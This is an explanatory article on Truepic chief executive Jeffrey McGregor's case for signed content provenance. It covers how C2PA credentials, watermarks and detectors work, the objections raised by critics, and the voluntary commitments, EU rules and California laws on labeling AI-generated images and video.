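# Jeffrey McGregor on deepfakes, elections and rules for labeling AI-generated content

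## Who McGregor is and how signed provenance works

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording, made or altered with AI, that falsely shows a real person, place or event and seems authentic. It is one kind of synthetic media, which covers any image, video or audio that AI has generated or substantially altered, whether or not it passes as real. Once anyone could produce a convincing fake by typing a request, legislators, election officials and technology companies began looking for ways to tell viewers what they were seeing. One approach relies on provenance, a record of where a media file came from and how it has changed since. Jeffrey McGregor sells technology for making such records. In 2023 he argued publicly that the tools already worked and that some online platforms would probably need legislative pressure to display the records.

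McGregor is the chief executive of Truepic, a San Diego company (Truepic, 2026). He told Kaptur, a site about imaging technology, that he previously ran Dash, a mobile payments start-up, and joined Truepic's founder, Craig Stack, after Dash was sold in 2016. Truepic's customers are mostly businesses that rely on photographs to make decisions. *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (Mounir Ibrahim, 2024) names Equifax and TransUnion, which use the technology to check companies that want to buy credit reports, and insurers such as USAA, which use it in handling claims. In February 2021, Truepic was one of the six founders of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, which publishes an open technical standard for signed provenance.

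The other five founders were Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel and Microsoft. According to the founding announcement by C2PA (2021), the coalition combined the technical work of two older projects. Adobe led the Content Authenticity Initiative, which gave creators a way to claim authorship, and Microsoft and the BBC led Project Origin, which dealt with disinformation in news. In a statement for the launch, McGregor called provenance "the only viable, scalable long-term solution" to restoring trust in what people see online.

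Truepic earns money from the technology that McGregor wants everyone to adopt. In a 2023 interview with Justin Hendrix, *Project Demonstrates Potential of New Transparency Standard for Synthetic Media*, McGregor put the price at "fractions and fractions of a penny" per signed file and said that every piece of content generated on the internet should carry a signature. Universal signing would create a very large market for his product, though Truepic would share it, since the standard is royalty-free and other firms can issue the necessary certificates. The company's emphasis has also shifted, and its January 2026 announcement was about retail, recall and warranty fraud, not elections or social media. But in 2024, as Ibrahim told the Senate, Truepic also ran the certificate service behind the signatures on OpenAI's images, and a labeling law would create more business of that sort.

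McGregor's recorded views on policy come mainly from press interviews. Ibrahim, a former American diplomat who is now Truepic's chief communications officer and head of public affairs, speaks for the company in Congress. He testified before a House subcommittee in November 2023 and a Senate subcommittee a year later. The two have not asked for quite the same things. McGregor spoke of legislative pressure on platforms. Ibrahim's written recommendations to the Senate called for public education, research funding and continued engagement with policymakers, but did not include a mandate for platforms. In 2021 McGregor saw only one viable solution, whereas Ibrahim (2026) wrote in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions* that authentication "is not a silver bullet".

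### From capture to check

Signed provenance starts when a camera app or an image generator produces a file. The software writes statements about the file, such as when it was created, with what tool, and whether AI made it. The C2PA standard calls these statements assertions and the complete signed record a Content Credential. According to a C2PA white paper (2025), every credential must contain at least a list of actions ("created", "edited") and data that ties the record to one particular file.

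That piece of data is a hash. A hash function computes a short number of fixed length from a file of any size, and changing a single pixel value gives a completely different number. SHA-256, a common choice, has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, or about 10⁷⁷, so nobody can realistically find an altered picture with the same hash as the original.

Next comes the signature. The signer holds a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Call the image data F and its hash h = H(F). The software puts h, along with hashes of the other assertions, into a summary c, and uses the private key to compute a signature s from c. Anyone who later receives a file F′ with this record attached can run two tests:

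- Does H(F′) equal h? If not, someone has changed the image since the signing.
- Does s match c under the public key? If not, someone has changed the record.

A forger can alter the picture, compute a new hash and sign again, but only with a different key. So the viewer's software also has to check whose key it is, and the standard uses certificates to identify the owner.

McGregor explained this part to Hendrix by comparing it to the SSL certificates that secure websites. When a browser opens a bank's site, it receives a certificate confirming that the key belongs to that web address. The certificate comes from a certificate authority, an organization that the browser's maker trusts. C2PA uses the same certificate format and keeps its own list of trusted authorities. Truepic issues a separate certificate for each photo or video, whereas a website uses one for all its visitors.

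The comparison is sound as engineering, but signed media files share the limits of web certificates. A certificate shows that a visitor has reached the site named in the address bar, and a dishonest shop can get one as easily as an honest one. Browsers can warn people about a site with no certificate because nearly every reputable site has one, but most photographs still carry no signature, so a warning on each of them would be useless. Photographs also have to remain checkable long after a certificate has expired, so the standard lets an independent time-stamping service confirm that the file and its record existed while the certificate was still valid.

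An app, website or video player that supports the standard checks the record on the viewer's side. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for software developers, lists four possible results: trusted, valid, invalid and not present. "Trusted" is the strongest and requires both an intact file and a signer on a recognized list. In April 2023 Truepic and the studio Revel.ai released a deepfake of the writer Nina Schick, made with her participation, with an icon in the corner of the picture. Moving the cursor over the icon opened a panel that labeled the video as containing AI-generated content and showed who had made it and when. (Truepic's *About Us* lists Schick among the company's advisers.) The icon only worked in a compatible player, and McGregor acknowledged that none of the big video players yet supported the standard.

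McGregor said that any later change to the file breaks the signature and makes the icon disappear. That is true of changes made in software that does not support the standard. An editing program that does support it checks the old credential, makes the change, and signs a new credential that lists the earlier version as an "ingredient", which gives the viewer a history of the file. That history can have gaps. If someone crops a photo in an ordinary program and then opens it in a compatible one, the new signer vouches for the result, including the crop, according to C2PA's explainer for general readers. And because the file does not normally contain the original picture, the viewer cannot test the older credential directly and has to rely on the editing program's note that it passed.

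A valid signature shows who signed the file and that the file has not changed since, but not whether the scene is true. A signing camera will also produce a valid signature for a photo of a staged event or a screen. Sam Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, raised the problem of photographed screens when discussing a new iPhone feature in which the camera sensor itself signs the raw pixels. He called the feature the most reliable capture method yet seen. Apple backs the signature with a statistical check for fraud, but its technical paper left open whether that check looks for photographs of screens.

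A missing signature doesn't show that a file is fake either. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without credentials, but then tells readers to assume nothing about a file purely because it has or lacks them. The second answer is the safer guide, because using the standard is optional and a genuine photograph from an older phone has no credential.

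### Watermarks, labels and detection

A watermark is a signal in the content itself. SynthID, which Google DeepMind developed, changes an image's pixels in ways that people cannot see but matching software can detect. Because the signal is part of the picture, it can survive a screenshot that strips out the signed record, but it carries much less information than that record. OpenAI explains on its help page that a SynthID mark detected in an OpenAI image is evidence that one of its tools processed the picture, but not of how much the tool changed. Someone who lightly retouches a real photograph in ChatGPT may get the same mark as someone who generates an entire scene.

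Watermark detection is also statistical, whereas checking a signature gives a yes or no. In figures OpenAI published for its text watermark, a detector set to wrongly flag 1% of passages caught 69.0% of watermarked passages in Spanish and 42.2% in Romanian. The company then strengthened the signal for the weaker languages. A detector also finds only the marks it was built to find. Google's public SynthID checker covered four companies as of October 2026, and a clean result does not prove that a person made the file, as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*.

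Labels are visible or audible notices that content is AI-generated or altered, and they are the only one of these tools that an ordinary viewer notices without doing anything. A label is only as reliable as the decision about whether to apply it, and anyone can crop one off or paste one onto a genuine photo. The visible notice and the hidden signal are independent of each other. In August 2026, Google began letting users remove the visible mark from its AI images while the invisible SynthID stayed in place, as Bonk (2026) reported in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*. A person looking at an image without the visible mark sees nothing unusual, though software can still identify it.

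Detection is attractive because it needs no cooperation from whoever made the file. The software examines a finished image and estimates the probability that AI produced it. In *Analyzing Harms from AI-Generated Images and Safeguarding Online Authenticity*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Chandra (2024) wrote that detectors must keep improving as generators do, and that users still have to decide how far to trust a percentage. Gregory, who directs the human rights group WITNESS, told the House subcommittee in 2023 that detection was not yet reliable at scale or across different ways of making deepfakes (House Oversight Committee, *Advances in Deepfake Technology*, 2024). Ibrahim said in 2026 that AI still cannot reliably detect simple edits made without AI, such as a false date or location.

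Truepic and Reality Defender each have a commercial interest in criticizing the other's approach, though both make a fair point. Truepic sells provenance, and its spokesman doubts detection. The head of Reality Defender, which sells detection, has called provenance and watermarks the weaker approach because they depend on other companies taking part.

### One image, reposted

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a realistic picture of a flooded polling station. OpenAI's software signs the file. The user uploads it to a platform that strips the metadata (data stored alongside the pixels), including the credential. A second person takes a screenshot and posts it from another account with the caption "This is happening now." The table shows what a careful viewer with the right checking software can learn about the picture's origin at each stage.

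| Stage | Signed record alone | Signed record and watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Original file | OpenAI signed it, AI generated it, and nobody has changed it since | The same, with a second signal in agreement |
| Copy on the platform | Nothing | An OpenAI tool probably processed it |
| Screenshot | Nothing | The same, if the watermark survived |
| Repost | Nothing beyond the new account's name and date | The same, with more chance of damage from cropping or compression |

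No one here had to attack the cryptography. Platforms often strip credentials as a side effect of resizing and compressing uploads, and a screenshot is a new file without the credential. Copying the old credential onto the screenshot would not help, because the hash would not match and the checker would report the record as invalid. The platform could have read the credential on upload and shown a label before discarding it, but platforms choose whether to do this.

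OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives this kind of loss as the reason for adding SynthID to its images that May. In the example, the watermark preserves the most important fact, that an AI tool was involved in making the picture, but loses most of the detail. If the signer has stored a copy of the credential in an online repository, the detail can be recovered through a suitable watermark carrying an identifier that leads to the copy. A fingerprint, a looser kind of hash that also matches near-copies, can lead to it too, though C2PA recommends that a person review such matches because they are not exact.

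Somebody still has to suspect the picture and run a check. A viewer who scrolls past the flooded polling station can't see whether the image has a watermark. And if the first person had used a generator that adds no credential or watermark, every cell in the table would be empty from the start, as it would be for a real photograph of a flood taken on an ordinary phone.

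## McGregor's case for provenance and the objections to it

In April 2023 McGregor had a simple answer to platforms that discard a file's credential: get them to keep it and show it. He explained why in his interview with Hendrix, during the week in which Truepic released its signed deepfake of Nina Schick. The argument had five steps:

1. Anyone could now use an image generator, and the output was good enough to deceive people. He pointed to recent fakes of Pope Francis in a puffer jacket, Elon Musk in paparazzi shots and Donald Trump under arrest.
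2. The software for signing files existed, and so did an open standard.
3. Many companies that generate content with AI were willing to mark it. A studio like Revel.ai even welcomed the mark, since it credited the studio with the work.
4. The missing piece was platforms that would accept the marks and display them.
5. Some platforms were slow or unwilling, so it would probably take "some legislative pressure for certain companies to act."

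McGregor had only weak evidence that AI companies were willing to adopt provenance. Revel.ai was his partner in the project. Adobe had announced in March that its generator Firefly would sign its output, and Microsoft followed in May with Bing Image Creator, according to Truepic's *2023 in review*. But both companies had co-founded C2PA with Truepic, so their examples revealed little about the rest of the industry. McGregor's claim about the platforms was better supported. Ibrahim, who joined the interview, added that their incentives "are just not aligned right now."

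McGregor's request was general. He named no bill, regulator or penalty, either here or in his interviews with Axios and CNN that year. He had social networks in mind and thought Microsoft might move early. He did not say how large a platform must be for a rule to apply, what the label should look like, or what a platform should do with a file whose credential someone had removed. He also accepted that other standards might help. When Hendrix asked whether Truepic had talked to policymakers, Ibrahim answered rather than McGregor. Ibrahim had just returned from meetings in Washington and knew of Senate offices considering bills on transparency for high-risk content.

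"Pressure" may also mean something short of a law, such as the fear of regulation. In Axios' *A convincing AI-made video that tells on itself* (2023), McGregor named that fear as one reason companies were already interested in labeling.

### The signed deepfake

McGregor offered the Schick video, *Mirror of Reflection*, as proof that the tools worked. Revel.ai filmed Schick from many angles and trained an AI model on the footage until nobody could tell the output from the real woman, according to Truepic's *What happens if real is actually fake?* The partners then signed and time-stamped the video as AI-generated. *Deepfake Video Showcases Authenticating Watermark and Warns Against Synthetic Media’s Disinformation Power* (2023) quotes the script, in which the synthetic Schick asks what happens if people can no longer rely on their senses to judge what is authentic. Truepic also offered an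 embed code that let other websites support the standard.

The demonstration showed only that a studio that wanted to disclose its work, with a consenting subject, could attach a label that viewers saw if they used the right player. Nobody involved wanted to deceive anyone, so the video did not test what a hostile maker would do. McGregor was not trying to restrict AI, and said in Truepic's *First Digitally Transparent “Deepfake” Video Charts Path to More Authentic Internet* (2023) that marking would let AI-generated content "flourish" while limiting the damage to public information.

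### Doubt about real pictures

In May 2023 an image that seemed to show an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media and caused a brief sell-off in the markets before the authorities debunked it. *‘We no longer know what reality is.’*, a CNN report by Korn from that June, quoted McGregor calling it "truly the tip of the iceberg." He expected much more AI-generated content on social media and thought people were not prepared for it. The image illustrates his fear better than it supports his remedy, because platforms would have had no credentials to display if its maker used a generator that did not sign its output.

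He also told Korn, "When anything can be faked, everything can be fake." He had already made this point to Hendrix, saying that as fakes spread they discredit real content too, and people lose the shared facts they need for decisions about anything from dating to politics. This gives an advantage, usually called the liar's dividend, to people with something to hide. A politician caught on a genuine recording can call it a deepfake, and voters may believe the claim because they know deepfakes exist. McGregor did not use the term in these interviews, but the idea is the strongest part of his case. A signature added at the moment of capture gives the person who made the genuine recording evidence to answer with, which labels on AI content cannot do.

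McGregor's warnings probably make the problem worse. He told Axios, "You should not trust digital video at this point," and anyone who follows that advice will doubt a genuine recording of a bribe as much as a fake one.

Axios also objected that labeling synthetic video doesn't help if most real video has no label. McGregor replied that labels on AI content could educate people and encourage other honest companies, but he accepted that most content of all kinds would need a label. An example with invented numbers shows how large that share has to be. In the example, 100 of 10,000 pictures are malicious fakes with no signature, and the other 9,900 are genuine.

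- If cameras sign 5% of the genuine pictures, 9,405 genuine ones remain unsigned. The chance that an unsigned picture is fake is 100 in 9,505, or 1.05%, compared with 1% for all the pictures together.
- If cameras sign 99% of them, only 99 genuine ones remain unsigned. The chance rises to 100 in 199, or about 50%.

A viewer learns almost nothing from a missing signature until nearly everyone signs, and even then half of the unsigned pictures in this example are real.

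McGregor also worried about private people. He told Hendrix that non-consensual deepfake pornography would spread locally, from person to person, and would hurt people who had been harmed before. Ibrahim gave the example of a fake recording of a school principal making racist remarks, which is harder to debunk than a picture of Trump in handcuffs. Both men called for media literacy but admitted that it would be slow. A label could help the principal if the forger used a tool that applied one. Labels and media literacy do very little against sexual deepfakes, because the victim suffers even when every viewer knows that the video is fake. A law against that harm has to deal with making and sharing the material, which is different from what McGregor asked for.

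### From voters to insurance claims

McGregor's public remarks after 2023 gradually moved toward business fraud. In September 2023 he endorsed a voluntary framework on synthetic media from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups (Truepic (2023) published his statement). In October 2024 he filmed the first video to carry YouTube's new "captured with a camera" label, which identifies real footage rather than AI content. He shot it at the San Diego Zoo's elephant enclosure, the setting of YouTube's first video, as reported in Tubefilter's *YouTube shares the deets about where its videos come from* (2024). A month later, he gave an interview to the blog of Qualcomm, which was building Truepic's software into its phone chips. In the resulting post, *Trust what you see* (2024), he said that "AI is not the problem" and talked mostly about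 phones. The post mentions the presidential election and coming regulation but quotes nothing from McGregor on either.

By September 2025 McGregor was speaking about the financial sector. When Truepic launched a network through which lenders and other firms can share warnings about suspicious devices and images, it quoted him on criminals who use devices and AI "to scale deception" (Truepic, 2025). He later wrote *Why you need to understand Visual Risk today*, an essay for business leaders, after OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2. In one of the essay's examples, which involves no AI, a fraudster walks into a department store with an app that falsifies the phone's location, photographs a piece of jewelry as if it were at home, insures it, and reports it lost months later. The essay does not cover elections or legislation. The 2026 announcements in Truepic's *Newsroom* are nearly all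 about insurance, warranties and lending. In a partnership with OtterBox, Truepic authenticated images for more than 100,000 warranty claims in four months.

This was only a change of emphasis, since fraud had been part of the pitch for years. Biometric Update's *Truepic raises $26M to fight deepfakes and image fraud* covered a 2021 funding round, and in 2023 McGregor told Korn that interested customers were "anyone that is making a decision based off of a photo." Ibrahim still writes about policy. In October 2026 he proposed that AI systems should use authenticated images when they make important decisions.

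McGregor's claims for the technology have become more modest. In 2023 he told Hendrix that consumers could "now stop guessing" whether something was a deepfake. In the later essay he wrote that C2PA records and watermarks are "often stripped or lost" online and that there is no foolproof way to identify AI there. He now recommends controlled capture, in which a policyholder has to take a new photo of the damaged car in a specialized app. That works for an insurer because it can refuse any picture from elsewhere, but a social network that refused every unsigned photo would turn away most of what its users post.

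### Forgers who will not sign

Ben Colman, the chief executive of Reality Defender, criticized provenance in the autumn of 2023, after a White House executive order endorsed watermarking and content authentication. In Fox Business' *President Biden's AI executive order has 'dangerous limitations'*, he compared the plan to building locks that take only one kind of key and expecting burglars to follow the protocol. He argued that criminals and state-backed hackers would stay outside the "walled garden" of the large technology companies, and he thought the arrangement favored those companies too much.

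Colman is right about the forgers, and Truepic now agrees with him. Truepic's *Visual risk is growing*, an unsigned post from 2025, concedes that labeling AI "will simply not be enough" because bad actors will use tools that leave no mark. Ibrahim made the same concession in 2026 and added that people had downloaded models stripped of their safeguards by one free program, Heretic, more than 13 million times. This defeats McGregor's most ambitious claim, that viewers could stop guessing once platforms displayed credentials, but not the more modest claim that displaying them is worthwhile. If the mark survived, a label would still reach people who see an AI picture from a mainstream tool reposted as news. Colman's objection also does not apply to a photographer who wants to prove that a genuine picture came from a camera.

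Colman's company, Reality Defender, also argued in *Dangerous Limitations in the AI Executive Order* (2023) that watermarks are easy to remove and fake. It cites University of Maryland research in which the team removed watermarks from AI images and added them to images made by people. The statement treats "provenance watermarking" as a single technology, but the objection applies more to watermarks than to signed provenance records. Anyone can strip a signed record too, but nobody can forge one without the signer's private key.

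The charge of self-interest is partly fair. Colman said the big companies were asking the public to trust them and do without regulation. That does not describe McGregor, who wanted legislators to pressure platforms. But Truepic is close to the companies Colman had in mind, and lists Adobe and M12, Microsoft's venture fund, among its investors. C2PA also decides which certificate authorities count as trusted, so a small group of companies could still become gatekeepers.

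Reality Defender urged the government to prioritize the detection it sells and described its own models as "created without conflict of interest." The two companies also seek the same customers. In *Ben Colman, Reality Defender*, Fox (2026) interviewed Colman for a travel insurance magazine about fake medical claims. Detection would also have to be very good to replace provenance. Columbia Journalism Review reported on a study by researchers in Australia and South Korea in which the best models caught AI-generated content about two-thirds of the time. In an example Reality Defender itself gave Korn, its software rated a deepfake of Tom Cruise 53% "suspicious", which gives the user little help in deciding whether it is real. Those results are probably out of date, though the generators have improved as well.

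McGregor and Colman agree on more than their marketing suggests. Colman told Fox Business that provenance was a helpful tool, though not the only one. He was also pressing elected officials for a way to inform users before manipulated content went viral, perhaps a score or a red or green checkbox. Both men wanted politicians to make sure viewers saw a notice, but they disagreed about which technology should supply it.

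### Records that identify the photographer

WITNESS, Gregory's organization, has a different worry, that provenance may work well enough to expose people. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, quotes a scenario from the group's report on C2PA and privacy. A documentary filmmaker installs editing software that supports the standard and enters her name, email address and country. By default, the program attaches those details to every file she exports, and the setting that turns this off is in an advanced panel she has never opened. Later she films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organizing without official recognition. She tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file contains her name.

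According to the report, even if a photographer's name is left out, someone who collects their published files could work out who they are and where they had been by combining locations, times and device identifiers that are harmless individually. Without any change to the standard, a government could also require journalists to register with a national authority before their work may carry verified credentials.

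The best reply is that a camera can sign a picture without recording who held it. Gregory credits Apple with doing this in the iPhone feature he reviewed in September 2026. Every finished reference image carries the same Apple signature, and the check does not rely on location. Truepic's own Lens app, as Korn described it in 2023, recorded the date, time, location and device. An insurer wants those details, but a protester may need to hide them. Truepic did describe the tools behind the Schick video as "privacy-first and opt-in", but McGregor also wanted every piece of content on the internet to carry a signature, which conflicts with that aim. In the example where cameras sign 99% of genuine pictures, the few unsigned ones would include pictures by people with good reason to leave the record off, and viewers would trust those pictures no more than the fakes. *Ticks or it didn't happen*,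 an earlier WITNESS study that Gregory co-wrote, asked what happens if the checkmarks "work too well" and who might be left out.

Good design can't stop a government from demanding names, so the law has to protect anonymity as well. McGregor's request was too general to include such a protection. WITNESS raised this as a condition for provenance, not as a reason to abandon it. The group generally supports transparency rules for AI, and Gregory and his colleagues began building their own tools for trustworthy capture about fifteen years ago. The objection is a strong argument against any rule that makes identity part of the label.

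### "Mitigation, not elimination"

Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told Korn that the aim of these tools is "mitigation, not elimination." He hoped they would make it impossible for a teenager in a basement to create an image that swings an election or moves the market by half a trillion dollars. Farid does not oppose provenance. He appeared on ABC News with Truepic and Adobe in August 2023 to discuss the standard, and Truepic now lists him as an adviser.

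His remark contradicts the promise that people can stop guessing, but McGregor had also made more modest claims. In the press release for the Schick video, he himself spoke of "mitigating" the damage. By Farid's test, labels on the output of popular generators are useful because they make casual deception harder. They become less useful each time a capable model that doesn't mark its output becomes free to download, because the teenager can get it too.

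Farid also wanted more from the platforms than McGregor did. He said they had to stop promoting fake content and start promoting real content. A social network could do everything McGregor asked for and still recommend the Pentagon picture to millions of people with a correct label.

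## Voluntary pledges, binding laws and what platforms did

McGregor predicted in April 2023 that certain companies would need legislative pressure before they acted. On July 21 that year, at the White House's request, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments on AI. In the fifth, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised "robust provenance, watermarking, or both" for AI-generated audio and visual content, along with tools for checking whether a file came from one of their systems.

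The promise left out text. It applied only to models more powerful than any yet released (DALL-E 2 was the benchmark for images), and only to systems introduced after a company had developed its watermark, for which there was no deadline. It also covered only content made with the companies' own systems. Google owns YouTube and Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, but neither promised to show a label on files from someone else's generator, as McGregor wanted them to do.

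The law firm WilmerHale noted in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) that the commitments lacked any enforcement mechanism, but thought them the administration's most serious step so far toward regulating AI. Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action" in its announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed in July 2024. Truepic was in none of these groups, and McGregor has made no known public statement on the commitments or on the EU's AI Act.

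Judging by what they disclosed, the signers kept their promise on provenance and watermarking better than any of the others. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on their disclosures up to the end of 2024, using 30 yes-or-no criteria drawn from the text of the commitments. The average was 52% across all the criteria but 92% for provenance and watermarking. Companies that make no audio or image models raised that average, because they got points automatically for having nothing to mark. The seven that do make them averaged 84%, and many followed C2PA's standard, though Apple scored zero.

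A company could earn those points by publishing documents about its marking system, without anyone checking how often a mark reached a viewer. It is also hard to know what the pledge changed, because Adobe and Microsoft, as founders of C2PA, would probably have marked their images anyway.

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that told federal agencies to develop "effective labeling and content provenance mechanisms." The order did not require platforms to label anything. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term.

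### Platforms before the laws applied

Several platforms acted without a law requiring them to. Google joined C2PA's steering committee in February 2024, TikTok and LinkedIn began reading Content Credentials in May, and Meta joined the committee in September. Ibrahim (2024) wrote in *The critical role of interoperable content transparency and provenance in AI policy* that LinkedIn, YouTube, Meta and TikTok had announced that they were using the credentials or intended to, "at various speeds and levels." A month later, Truepic told a Senate subcommittee that some of the world's most-used social media sites were already using them. X, which as Twitter had helped start Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019, left it after Elon Musk bought the company.

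This fits what McGregor had said, which was only that "certain companies" would need pressure. But the others may have acted out of fear of regulation rather than goodwill. The EU adopted its AI Act in the same year, and McGregor had already named that fear as one reason companies were interested in labels.

Deciding what to show people also proved harder than reading a credential. In the spring of 2024, Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on pictures that carried certain industry signals. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photos they had only retouched, and in July Meta changed it to "AI info." In September, Meta moved the label into a menu that viewers had to open, but only for content edited with AI rather than generated by it.

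In the autumn of 2025, The Washington Post made a fake video with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches Content Credentials, and uploaded it to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people look. That same autumn, Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on several large platforms that had promised to label such content. The platforms labeled about 30% of them.

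The Post's test used a single video, and both tests are now a year old. Still, they are the most direct evidence on McGregor's claim, because they measured whether platforms that receive a marked file tell the viewer, as he had asked them to. Two and a half years after his interview, platforms usually did not, including those run by companies on the standard's steering committee. Companies had joined voluntary efforts and made announcements much faster than they had added labels.

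### What Truepic asked of lawmakers

By then Truepic had made its own requests to Congress through Ibrahim. His written recommendations to the Senate in November 2024 did not call for a mandate on platforms, but his policy article from October was more open to one. He wrote that digital content must in future carry disclosures, "whether through mandates or industry-led best practices." He also quoted with approval a bipartisan group of senators who wanted Congress to consider requiring or incentivizing platforms to maintain access to provenance information.

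Ibrahim was firmest about interoperability, meaning that any company's software must be able to read a record made by another's. Watermarks usually aren't interoperable because reading one requires a decoder that a single company controls. He warned that legislators who say "watermarking" when they mean any kind of marking could end up favoring proprietary systems. This is a good point, though it also suits Truepic's business.

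The article presented a California bill, AB 3211, as a model, although the legislature had failed to pass it that summer. The bill would have required large platforms to label content using the provenance data they found in it. Ibrahim came close to McGregor's request by praising the bill.

### Europe's rules for makers and users

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets duties for providers and deployers of AI systems. A provider develops a system or offers it under its own name, and must mark the output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect it as AI-generated or altered. A deployer uses a system professionally, as an advertising agency might. Under the European Commission's *Article 50*, a deployer that makes a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. It must do so no later than when people first see or hear the content. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide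 annual turnover.

*Transparency as Architecture* (Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) lists three exemptions from the marking duty: tools that assist with standard editing, tools that do not substantially change the user's input, and uses that the law authorizes for detecting or prosecuting crime. The disclosure duty has a similar exemption for law enforcement. For evidently satirical, artistic or fictional works, the deployer can disclose in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The paper also points out that the Act requires marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible, but defines none of these terms in a way an engineer could test.

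The duties began to apply on August 2, 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending law had come into force six days earlier. Under the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), providers with systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply with the marking duty. Deployers got no extra time. Nobody has to label content that was already available before August.

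Most image generators were far from adequately marking their output as AI-generated. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used ones, from ChatGPT to obscure phone apps. They asked each for a picture of a PhD student and a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused the second prompt, they asked for a flood in Maastricht instead. Then they inspected the metadata, ran the available watermark detectors, and read the documentation and any published code.

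Nineteen of the 50 systems (38%) used some machine-readable mark, and five of those marked only some of their images. Twelve relied on metadata, and only five used C2PA. Nine systems put a visible label on the picture, but users could avoid it in five of them, often by paying, so four (8%) always showed one.

Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models in their own products marked their images. Among the other 40 systems, most of them built on somebody else's model, only 11 did. Watermarks in a model developer's own product were often missing from apps that other companies built on the same model. The researchers may have missed marks that companies kept secret, and they measured practice before the law applied, not compliance with it.

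This explains most of the gap between 38% and the White House signers' high scores. The pledge covered large companies, many of them already inclined to mark their output, and the makers of small phone apps never signed it. Many generators were giving platforms nothing to display, so McGregor's argument for legal pressure applies to generators as well as platforms. He had thought that AI companies were largely willing and that platforms had yet to do their part.

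### The Code of Practice and its gaps

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in June 2026 to show providers and deployers how to comply. Providers that sign it agree to combine digitally signed metadata with a watermark and to offer free detection tools (Santos and Castellanos, *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now In Effect*, 2026). The Code does not name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, concluded that only C2PA meets the Code's criteria for the metadata.

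According to the European Commission (2026), about 190 organizations had signed by the end of July, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. TikTok, xAI and Truepic were not on the list in September, although companies that sell marking technology may sign too. Signing has modest benefits. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) warns that regulators may send more requests for information to companies outside the Code. But under the amending law, such codes do not create a presumption that a signer has complied.

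Meta signed only days before the duties applied, and warned as it did so against a growing array of labels "overwhelming people," as PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026) reported. Meta appears to have signed reluctantly, under legal pressure, as McGregor had predicted, but the timing is weak evidence of this because the Commission had set a deadline of July 27 for the first list of signatories. Google signed the same week, and Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, presented the decision as a continuation of the company's work on C2PA and SynthID.

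WITNESS (2026), which took part in drafting the Code, welcomed it but complained that signers only have to flag content as made by AI, while a fuller record of where a file came from and what was changed is optional. WITNESS's other main complaint was about open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. The Code encourages their developers to mark output but doesn't require it, even though people often use these models to make some of the most harmful content.

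Suppose the person who invented the flooded polling station had made the picture at home with a downloaded model instead of ChatGPT. The picture could then reach the public unmarked without anyone breaking the law. The model's developer generally has no marking duty, because Article 50 applies to finished systems such as apps and websites. The user has no duty to disclose, because the rules exempt personal, non-professional use. Article 50 does not require the platform to label the post, because the platform neither built nor used the AI system.

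Santos and Castellanos of WITNESS say that the exemption for personal use pushes the burden onto platforms. But the Code only encourages platforms to preserve the metadata in what people upload, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the measures they may take. This puts some pressure on those platforms but falls well short of requiring them to read and display credentials.

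### California's rule for platforms

California's AI Transparency Act, signed in September 2024, originally covered only AI generators. A company whose system has more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio the system generates, offer users a visible label, and provide a free tool for checking content. AB 853, an amendment signed in October 2025, moved the law's starting date to August 2, 2026, the same as the EU's, and added duties for platforms starting January 1, 2027.

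AB 853 covers social networks, file-sharing sites, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. These platforms must detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, and tell users when the data reliably shows that content was generated or substantially altered by AI or captured by a camera. They must also let users inspect the data and, where technically feasible, must not knowingly remove it.

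| Measure | Who has to act | What they have to do | Must platforms display provenance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | AI companies that volunteered | Mark AI-generated audio and visual content | No |
| EU Article 50, marking | Providers of AI systems | Add a machine-readable mark | No |
| EU Article 50, disclosure | Professional users | Disclose deepfakes | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Organizations that sign | Follow set methods for marking and labeling | No, but it encourages them to keep metadata |
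| California, from August 2026 | Large generators | Add a hidden mark and offer a visible one | No |
| California, from January 2027 | Large platforms | Detect, show and preserve provenance data | Yes |

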